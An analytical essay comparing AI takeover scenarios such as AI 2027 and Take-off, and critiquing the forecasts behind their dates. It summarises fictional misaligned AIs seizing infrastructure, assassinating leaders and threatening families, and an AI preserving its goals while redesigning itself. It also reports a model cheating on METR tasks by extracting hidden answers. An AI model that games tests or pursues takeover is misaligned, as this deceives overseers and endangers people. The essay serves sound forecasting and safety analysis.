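Take-off begins at almost the same speed as in AI 2027. In February 2026, coding agents start to do work in hours that used to take teams of engineers days. By the middle of the year, AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic research, but total progress is only 1.5 times faster because the companies lack the computing power to run more experiments. During 2027, research reaches three times its earlier pace, which is about the pace in AI 2027 in January of that year.

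AI 2027's multiplier is 25 by August 2027, but in Take-off, the American leader, FrontierAI, and its Chinese rival, UnboundAI, don't come close to fully automating their research until summer 2028. UnboundAI releases superintelligent agents about half a year later. The Centre for Future Generations' story thus reaches superintelligence about a year later than AI 2027, a modest difference compared with everything else that changes.

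The public also gets access to the AIs much longer before the catastrophe. FrontierAI doesn't release a new model it has in 2027, but in November 2028 it releases its best system, Pantheon, and UnboundAI publishes the weights of two of its three superintelligent models. People live and work alongside superintelligence for about three years. Unemployment spikes in many countries, cyberattacks multiply, and authorities barely contain an engineered virus that terrorists release at an airport.

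The first mass-scale robot factories open at the end of 2029 and can make tens of thousands of humanoids a month. A year earlier, factories in AI 2027 are already making a million robots a month. In the "Loss of control" ending, the AIs wait until they control the important economic, military and digital infrastructure. Then, in early 2032, bird-sized drones assassinate dozens of political and corporate leaders within 24 hours. The new leaders, and surviving leaders whose families the AIs threaten, then push to build robots much faster.

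Rivalry among AIs slows the takeover in Take-off, although it speeds up the one in Veld's story. Most of the advanced AIs in Take-off are misaligned, and their goals often clash. They negotiate for months because each fears that open conflict would destroy them all. Agent-4 has to act before an aligned competitor overtakes it, but none of the AIs in Take-off seems to face such a deadline. The number of rivals probably affects the pace less than whether one of them is aligned with humans and catching up.

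Both endings of Take-off follow the same path until early 2030. In the ending where the AIs remain broadly in line with human welfare, most jobs disappear, and by 2032 humanity chooses to slow progress and think about what kind of future it wants. The same fast takeoff can lead to either outcome, depending on whether the AIs have the goals they appear to have.

### One breakthrough or a steady climb

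In AI 2027 and Take-off, AI progress speeds up gradually because each model helps build the next. Sable's story has one jump at the start and another three years later. The first jump depends on capabilities that current systems lack: humanlike long-term memory, reasoning in lists of numbers, and a "parallel scaling law" that lets a single mind perform better when it runs on more machines.

AI in Context, a video project that retold the story, quotes the book's arithmetic in its notes on what it changed. Sable thinks in vectors (lists of numbers), producing 100 a second on each of 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours, or more than a trillion in total. If each vector were worth one English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think them all. Like the subjective century in AI 2027, this figure measures the amount of thinking, not the progress it produces.

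The 80,000 Hours video retelling leaves out all three capabilities. In it, Sable reasons in ordinary text, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself. The group argues that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to produce a dangerous scenario. If so, the plot depends less on the first jump than it seems to.

In the second jump, an AI improves or replaces itself without losing its goals, a step that AI 2027 and Take-off also depend on. Sable tries this early and gives up, because ordinary training would change what it wants and it isn't yet clever enough to redesign itself by hand. It succeeds only after three years, once it fully understands its own workings. In AI 2027, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 about two months after its own arrival. In Take-off, the AIs spend six weeks working out how to build a successor that will pursue a weighted compromise among their goals.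 Veld's AIs have Consensus-1 running by spring 2028, but they are not entirely confident that it will honor their bargain.

These lengths look like guesses, and a lot depends on them. If Agent-4 had needed three years to build its successor, Agent-5 would have arrived in autumn 2030, after almost everyone dies in AI 2027. Some of the difference is reasonable, since Sable starts outside the lab with 2,000 GPUs while Agent-4 has a whole company's research effort behind it. But this gap in resources is hardly enough to settle whether the step takes weeks or years.

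Two older stories that Ånestrand compared show how much assumptions about computing power can speed up or slow down the timeline. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an escaped AI compromises a billion devices, trains itself on the stolen computing power, and eliminates humanity within a month of its arrival. In *AI and Leviathan*, AGI arrives around 2029, but shortages of data and computing power significantly delay superintelligence. Rogue AIs are a nuisance in that story but never its focus.

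### Which stories are forecasts

AI 2027 makes the strongest claim to be a forecast. The AI Futures Project calls it a best guess and says its goal is "predictive accuracy", while acknowledging that it shows one of many possible futures. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* is a more tentative forecast of a slower takeoff. Its author calls it a "mainline" scenario, but wrote it over three Sundays and no longer fully endorses some of the details.

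Veld's story is a conditional forecast of what he thinks would most likely happen if several companies were close together and Agent-4 fought back. He doesn't claim it will happen in 2027, and he expects many of the same dynamics in 2030 or 2035, because the plot depends more on the speed of takeoff than on its date.

Clymer offered his story as a nightmare rather than a prediction, so it isn't a failed forecast, even though June 2026 passed without the attack he described. That rules out his dates but not his claim that a takeover could fit into two years once it began. Yudkowsky and Soares separate their story from their prediction more sharply. They treat Sable's methods and timing as illustration and predict only the ending, much as a novice playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without foreseeing the moves.

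The Centre for Future Generations calls its scenarios "not predictive" and wrote them to help policymakers test their plans. Its team chose nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can make research at least three times faster, and sorted the combinations into a handful of distinct futures. The team picked the nine from a list of 25, leaving out a jump from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month. None of the nine sets the date or length of the takeoff, so the team set the dates in Take-off when writing the scenario, not through this sorting. In another of the five scenarios, AI plateaus and never becomes generally intelligent.

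The AI Futures Project released its latest scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list rather than another prediction.

The authors also borrowed from one another, so a shared date is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events in Veld's story and gave feedback on the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. Those scenarios also drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 story. Ånestrand took most of his timeline directly from AI 2027.

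## How the date of the first automated coder is set

*AI 2027* puts its superhuman coder in March 2027, and every later date in the story depends on it. The year came mainly from Kokotajlo's judgment. The published argument for it is a simulation in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) that extends a trend in data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Jurkovic was a part-time intern at METR at the time.

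### The time horizon

METR gives AI models and skilled people the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates each task by how long the people take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

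Each model attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%, called the 50% and 80% horizons. The 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon in the original data.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes a person, and models usually finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares models with a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours.

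### From a time horizon to a coder

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods starts from the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which was 15 minutes. Each forecaster then chose the horizon that would suffice for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years, about 80 times as long.

Lifland thought a six-month time horizon would be enough for an automated coder if METR's tasks resembled real work. He raised the figure to ten years because real projects give poorer feedback and because METR's human testers were slower than people who know the code, taking 5 to 18 times as long on problems from METR's own software. The estimate was very uncertain, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

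AI 2027 uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. It adds four months for the coder to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have their models before the public does.

Lifland also gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The table shows the effect of these shortening doublings, using their central values and leaving out the other adjustments.

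| Required 80% horizon | Constant 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters disagree about what a superhuman coder must be able to do. That disagreement moves the forecast date by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by about eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last. The shape of the curve therefore affects the date more than the definition of a superhuman coder does.

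Lifland put more weight on the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI roughly matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built and on which people get up to eight hours. It then adds time for each difference between those tasks and a coder's job at an AI company. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own estimates. The medians below are in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

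| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

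FutureSearch's total is more than twice Jurkovic's, even though FutureSearch gave the lowest of the three estimates for long tasks, the gap with the best data. Almost all of the disagreement is about the messier parts of the job, for which the forecasters had much less evidence.

Both methods also assume that AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives, so the calendar time is shorter than these sums. The results in April 2025 were as follows.

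| Median year for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgment, including outside factors | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

### A worked example

In January, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November, at 320 minutes. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours, or 120,000 minutes, would take a 375-fold increase, or about 8.6 doublings.

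METR's data give three plausible doubling times: 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. The first column of dates below comes from multiplying each doubling time by 8.6. The dates in the second column are for 80% reliability, assuming that the 80% horizon is still a fifth of the 50% horizon. Those in the third also use Lifland's ten-year requirement, to allow for messy work.

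| Doubling time | One work-year at 50% | One work-year at 80% | Ten work-years at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 131 days | Late 2028 | Autumn 2029 | End of 2030 |
| 196 days | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2031 | Mid-2033 |

The same measurement is therefore compatible with dates almost six years apart. Uncertainty about the starting point matters less, because METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5, 170 to 729 minutes, moves each date by only about one doubling time in either direction.

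The table could be too pessimistic because it doesn't account for doubling times getting shorter, but it could also be too optimistic about reliability. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about twelve hours but an 80% horizon of just over an hour.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the simulation. Lifland checked it for factual errors before publication, then replied in a comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. The two paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

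titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. However large *n* becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028, and after that the formula gives meaningless numbers. titotal saw no good reason for this particular curve, or for the 10%, which the original simulation treated as certain. Another curve with three adjustable numbers fitted METR's data about equally well, but it predicted a horizon of only a few months in 2030.

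Lifland conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible. He thought that an AI able to do 100-year tasks would need little more to do 1,000-year ones. titotal answered that the curve goes from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, without counting help from AI researchers, and that neither computing power nor training data changes much in that time. The objection also applies at the task lengths that matter for the forecast, because each doubling takes less than four weeks by the time the curve reaches Lifland's ten-year requirement.

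The 45-month limit also makes the forecast insensitive to how capable AI is today. When a Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. Lifland replied, in a note added to his and Jurkovic's write-up, that anyone who assumes a much lower starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth. His reply addresses the 15-nanosecond case but doesn't help much with realistic disagreements, such as the 80-fold one between the two forecasters.

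titotal also thought that the evidence was too thin for so many assumptions. METR's data then consisted of eleven models, and titotal drew six curves through them that put the superhuman coder anywhere from within a year to never. METR itself had compared an exponential with a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date, and found that the exponential fitted much better.

One of the forecasters' arguments for faster growth was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. If so, progress in the public data would look faster than it really was, which counts against faster growth. Lifland withdrew the argument.

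The RE-Bench part of the second method had a different problem. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, with a ceiling the forecasters had chosen, but the simulation used their own estimates of the date instead of the curve. Lifland defended setting the ceiling by hand because a curve fitted without a preset ceiling levelled off at about 0.5, below the 1.0 that METR's reference solutions already scored. He also defended adjusting the results by judgment, but agreed that the write-up should have explained this better and that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary.

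titotal's complaint about AI speeding up research was more technical. Run backward, the formula implied that progress in early 2025 was already about two thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic believed that AI had sped up algorithmic research by only 3–30%. In December 2025 the forecasters reported a bug in this formula. In their example, the multiplier halfway to the superhuman coder should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug had made the median about nine months too early. The corrected formula also removes titotal's problem, since its multiplier approaches 1 in the past instead of falling toward zero.

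The published graph was the clearest mistake. The *AI 2027* website and its authors' posts showed a rising curve beside METR's data, and Alexander called it AI 2027's prediction. Lifland had drawn this curve instead of taking it from the simulation. It was simpler, with each doubling 15% shorter than the last, instead of 10%, so that it would reach a superhuman coder at about the right time. The website's version also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice its measured horizon and left out the two earliest models.

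When Lifland compared the curve with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, the curve barely fell within their range. He apologized and said he had run out of time to make a proper graph. He added that new models would have been slightly above a correct curve instead of right on it. The mistake therefore made the match look much closer than it was, though it didn't make AI 2027 look more accurate by hiding slow progress.

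Lifland had already revised the simulation in May 2025, after suggestions from Peter Johnson, but had not yet announced the changes. The largest change took better account of diminishing returns to research. Together, the changes moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the simpler method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other. titotal thought most of the objections still applied to the new version.

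The two sides never agreed on whether such a simulation is worth publishing. titotal wanted each part to have either a strong theoretical justification or a test against data. Lifland replied that this wasn't yet possible for many factors that clearly matter, and that his was the "least bad" model available. He still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 25–40%, and at more than 10% even if the doublings didn't inherently get shorter.

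Those replies support 2027 as a serious possibility, but they don't make the simulation strong evidence for it. The simulation's most influential parts are judgments, as Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged in a disclaimer that December. By then the AI Futures Project had built a replacement model.

### The measure reaches its limits

METR's data has improved since titotal's critique, but more slowly than the models have. METR's January 2026 update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. With the revised tasks, new testing software and a slightly different set of models, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

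In March METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth. It also showed that the estimates still depended heavily on the choice of tasks. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on the ones METR keeps private. No task was longer than 30 hours, so there was little evidence of where the best models start to fail.

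Most of these problems are small compared with the choice of doubling time. The difference between twelve hours and seven amounts to about two months at 89 days per doubling, or five months at 196. The correction didn't change the trend much either. Dror Poleg's chart of METR's later results, up to April 2026, shows doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The next month METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three incompatible results. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

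| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of the three figures robust. The lowest and highest are more than four doublings apart, which would move the dates in the worked example by at least a year. METR concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and couldn't fully automate AI research.

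On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new set of measurements that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length is doubling every 3.6 months.

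If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a 2,000-hour horizon is between five and six doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling from Astra's release in September 2026, models would reach it around May 2028, between the two faster dates in the first column of the worked example. This is only a rough check because the figures are secondhand, but they suggest that the fast trend has continued on longer tasks.

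The results were much weaker where success is hard to check automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test involves deciding what is worth measuring, which is a part of research that a superhuman coder doesn't have to do. So the test-design result is stronger evidence against an early superhuman AI researcher than against an early superhuman coder.

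Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same month, poses the more serious challenge to the coder's date. Using data on how OpenAI's own staff use AI, Naam found that the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. The data cover only four months at one company. Lifland and Jurkovic treated the gap between tests and real work as a fixed amount, either a longer required horizon or some extra months. If AI improves more slowly at real work than on tests, the gap keeps widening and no fixed allowance is enough.

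Another METR study points toward an earlier date. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, although it was very unsure of that share. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

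The Anthropic figure may put progress roughly on AI 2027's schedule, rather than several months ahead of it, as the blogger Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If half of progress comes from algorithms, as the AI Futures Project assumes, and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, the figure implies a progress multiplier of about 2.4. AI 2027 has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so a steady rise would give about 2.5 in October 2026. But like the time horizon, the Anthropic figure mostly reflects tasks that are easy to check, so it doesn't show whether real coding work is keeping up.

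## How automated AI research turns years into months

Even after AI can code better than any human, a great deal of research would remain before superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates for that research add up to 118 years if humans do it without AI. In *AI 2027* it takes nine months, because AIs do the research and get faster as they go.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast converts years to months one milestone at a time. They estimate how long a company that has just reached a milestone would take to reach the next one with the same number of human researchers and the same chips, but without using its new AI for research. They then divide this human-only time by the progress multiplier, which rises along the way. Lifland told AXRP that dividing is legitimate because the humans and the AIs start from the same point, with the same discoveries left to make. The original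 timelines model got this step wrong because it ignored that discoveries get harder to find.

The table gives their medians for each step. The two calculated columns show how long each step takes if the multiplier stays at its starting value, and if it rises to the next milestone's value.

| Step | Human-only time (80% interval) | Multiplier, start to end | Calculated, constant multiplier | Calculated, rising multiplier | In *AI 2027* |
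|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a separate 15% chance of zero | 5 to 25 | 9.6 months | 4.8 months | 5 months |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 9.1 months | 3.6 months | 3 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 4.6 months | 1.9 months | 1 month |
| Sum | 118 years | | 23 months | 10 months | 9 months |

The time humans alone would need grows about fivefold from one step to the next. The steps still get shorter because the multiplier grows at least as fast.

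### The first step, worked through

At a constant multiplier of 5, four human-only years take 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 years, or about ten months. The story takes half as long because the multiplier reaches 25 by the end of the step. Kokotajlo and Lifland make it rise exponentially, which means by the same percentage for each equal share of the work. If a step needs *H* human-only years and the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*, the calendar time is

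*H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*).

For the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the formula gives 4 × 0.16 ÷ 1.61, or 0.4 years. Halfway through the work, the multiplier is already 11. The formula also gives 0.30 and 0.16 years for the two later steps, matching the medians from the published simulation. The simulated median for the first step is slightly shorter, at 0.3 years, because the simulation includes the 15% chance that no further work is needed.

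With the same rising multiplier, 1.5 human-only years would take less than two months and ten would take a year. These inputs give roughly a 60% chance that the step takes less than the story's five months, so *AI 2027* is slightly slower than its authors' median here. It is faster than their median only in the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to superintelligence, which takes one month instead of two.

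The outside forecasters from FutureSearch expected a slower pace. Their medians were 0.55 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and one year to get from there to a superintelligent AI researcher. They thought humans alone would need only 11.5 years for the second step, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, so they evidently expected much less help from AI. Their figures imply that AI would make progress about 12 times faster on average during that step, compared with more than 60 times in the takeoff forecast.

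### Nine years of progress in nine months

With the multipliers from the story's calendar, January to September 2027 brings

(2 × 3) + (3 × 4) + (2 × 10) + 25 + 50 = 113 months of algorithmic progress.

The sum from March to the end of July is only 32 months, short of the 48 that the takeoff forecast requires for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The gap is minor because the multiplier presumably also rises between the stated dates, and the SAR arrives during August.

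The AI Futures Project attributes only half of normal progress to algorithms, so a multiplier of *m* speeds up total progress by a factor of (*m* + 1) ÷ 2. Over the nine months, that comes to (113 + 9) ÷ 2 = 61 months of normal progress, or about five years.

This halving matters for comparing 2027 with earlier years, when computing power also grew. It doesn't double the length of the steps in the table, because the human-only times are already estimates for a company that gets no more chips.

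### Where the human-only times come from

The four years for the first step combine several guesses about what a superhuman coder would still lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that it lacks almost nothing, since people are bad at guessing which skills AI will find hard. They give a 25% chance that it lacks suitable training exercises, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, and think human engineers could build these in about two years. They give a 30% chance that the exercises need much more computing power, and a 30% chance that there is a scientific gap, such as the need to learn from far less data. They estimate about five years for each of the last two cases, with a range of two to fifteen.

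AI 2027's forecasters have a general reason for not expecting longer delays. They think most barriers that would rule out a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also have ruled out a superhuman coder in March of that year. Their estimate therefore applies only if the coder arrives early. Lifland made a similar point on the AXRP podcast, saying that early automation of coding would suggest that AI needs relatively little extra research and computing power to improve. If the coder arrived in the 2030s instead, four years might well be too short.

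The 19 years for the second step come from a formula for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of the total research done improves AI's research skill by a fixed factor. They suppose that it takes ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, to produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match its best. Closing that gap therefore multiplies the total by 1.5. A SIAR is two more gaps of the same size beyond the best researcher, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34 (15 × 1.5²). The difference is 19 years.

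If closing the gap between the median and the best researcher took ten years instead of five, the total would grow from 10 to 20 and then to 80, leaving 60 years to go. At the same multipliers, the step would take eleven months instead of three and a half.

For the last step, they extend the formula by another one and a half jumps of the same size to cover outperforming the best people in a whole field, and doing so in every kind of cognitive work. The interval runs up to a million years, which they think is probably too high.

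Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times were the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. The multipliers at least have some survey evidence to support them.

### How the authors estimate the multipliers

A superhuman coder might make coding about 100 times faster, but experiments would still take time to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore looked for ways that faster coding could make better use of chips. The most important is to concentrate the chips on one project. If a company today gave its best team all of its chips instead of a fifth, the team might go only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would often sit idle while people wrote code. With almost instant coding, the team could go nearly five times faster.

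They guess that this flexibility speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments and less waste each contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments contribute 1.1 to 1.5. They deduct up to a fifth because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots. The product is about 5.8, and they settle on 5. A similar list for the SAR gives 417, which they reject as too high. They acknowledge that this is also a reason to suspect that 5 is too high.

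For the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on surveys instead. If every researcher worked thirty times faster but the company had no more chips, each hour of work would come with a thirtieth of the usual computing power. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of their computing power would slow them to 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on computing power, and estimated 22% for a thirtieth. At 22% of a thirtyfold speedup, research would go about 7 times as fast.

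Their formula actually gives 26%, or nearly 8, but this error is small compared with the judgment involved. If they had kept the poll's 60%, the answer would have been about 14.

AI 2027 then multiplied by 3 for having thirty times as many researchers, and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the company's best. The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company with only its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one with only median researchers. Real companies already have a mixture, so the forecasters took the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5. After a deduction for lost diversity, the resulting multiplier was 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

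Kokotajlo and Lifland checked their estimate of 26 against another survey, in which five current or former employees of leading companies imagined having thirty copies of every colleague, each working thirty times faster. On average, they expected overall progress to speed up about fivefold. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that to get the speedup for algorithms alone, then multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality, which gave about 24. They were surprised that the two results were so close, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because both use the 2.5 from the eight friends.

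The rise from 25 to 250 depends on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. In the survey of friends, the median estimate was that the best researchers' taste alone made progress 3.25 times as fast as median researchers' taste did. A SIAR is two such gaps above the best human, which would multiply the speed of progress by 3.25², or about 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superintelligence would multiply it by a further 8.

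Lifland told AXRP that research taste matters more than coding for a very fast takeoff. In the project's newer model, even unlimited coding labor speeds up research only about fifteenfold, because the company still has a fixed number of chips and no better ideas about how to use them. Better taste makes every experiment more valuable. But he also said that essentially nobody had publicly studied how quickly AIs improve at it. The largest multipliers therefore come from taking a handful of people's estimates of how much human researchers differ in taste and extrapolating them to AIs far outside the human range.

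### The slow-company argument

People who doubt these multipliers often think that chips limit research so much that more labor would hardly help. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland test that belief by asking what would happen with less labor. They compare three imaginary companies that use the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an H100, a common AI chip.

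| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading company | Today's mix, after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a real company whose AIs match the best human researchers and do fifty years of work in one calendar year. SlowCorp has enormous computing power but only a week to use it. Greenblatt thinks NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's achievements in at most about a tenth of its year. He argues that if losing that much labor slows research tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold, and his best guess is twentyfold.

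The comparison could fail if labor has sharply diminishing returns near its present level. A farm would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of its water, but might hardly benefit from a hundred times more. Greenblatt replies that computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so today's balance between researchers and chips is unlikely to be the point where returns fall sharply. He also imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people, and who could doubt that human speed would help them for the same reasons that people doubt the value of faster AIs.

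The alien example shifts the burden of proof, but one of SlowCorp's handicaps doesn't imply an equal gain from speeding research up. People lose much of a week getting started on a project, as Greenblatt acknowledges, but only a small part of a year. A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised a different objection, that progress may depend on how many very large experiments a company can run.

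Even if the multiplier is right, it supports a slower takeoff than *AI 2027* describes. Greenblatt thinks a multiplier above 20 would probably bring at least three years of overall AI progress within a year. *AI 2027* fits about three years of progress into August and September 2027 alone.

### The argument in seven premises

The case for such a fast takeoff can be set out as follows.

1. People build a superhuman coder without a large speedup from earlier AI.
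2. The coder makes algorithmic research about five times faster, although experiments still need chips and time.
3. From there, human researchers alone would need only a few years to build an AI that matches the best of them at every part of the research.
4. Copying such AIs, running them faster and improving their research taste raises the multiplier to 25 and then into the hundreds.
5. Each advance improves the AIs' research ability by more than enough to make up for the growing difficulty of the next advance.
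6. Skill at AI research carries over to other cognitive work without years of trial and error in the outside world.
7. The company uses its best AIs for research at once, and nobody stops it.

If premise 1 fails, the start date changes, but the intervals after it may not. Premise 2 also has a limited effect. An AI coder that only doubled the pace of research would lengthen the first step from about five months to nine, provided the multiplier still reached 25. Halving every multiplier in the table would increase the total from ten months to twenty-one.

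Premise 4 matters far more. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the 118 human-only years would take almost 24 calendar years. If it rose only to 25, they would still take about five. *When Decades Become Days*, an outside analysis of *AI 2027*, gives an example of four improvements that might together produce a multiplier of 2,500, each of them remarkable on its own. AIs would have to choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each, avoid bugs that would ruin half of them, and use one twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment.

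Researchers often express premise 5 as a number, *r*, which is how many times AI's research ability doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Progress keeps speeding up while *r* is above 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median case implies an *r* of about 4. Tom Davidson, who published an influential economic model of takeoff in 2023, estimated 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland think he gives too little weight to new abilities that older methods could never have reached with any amount of computing power. That is plausible, but such abilities are the hardest kind of progress to measure, so *r* could easily be much closer to 1 than they assume.

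The takeoff forecast supports premise 6 less than its importance deserves, since Kokotajlo and Lifland allow only about half a jump for extending research skill to every other field. *When Decades Become Days* gives the example of Waymo, which has spent many years improving its self-driving cars by testing them on real roads. When the company rented a parking lot in San Francisco, its idle cars began honking at one another at night, which its engineers apparently had not foreseen. An AI that learned business or medicine entirely inside a datacenter would have to anticipate many such surprises. If premise 6 is false, superintelligence in the broad sense would take longer, but AI research itself could still speed up.

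## Whether compute and hard-to-automate work would slow the research loop

A multiplier of 50 or 250 implies that nearly all the work of improving a model goes faster, including the parts AI does badly and the running of experiments on chips. Hard-to-automate work would mainly lengthen the takeoff in *AI 2027* from months to years. A shortage of computing power for experiments, or steeply diminishing returns to research, could stop the acceleration altogether.

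### Amdahl's law

Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) appeared in the same month as AI 2027. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest stays at its old speed, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

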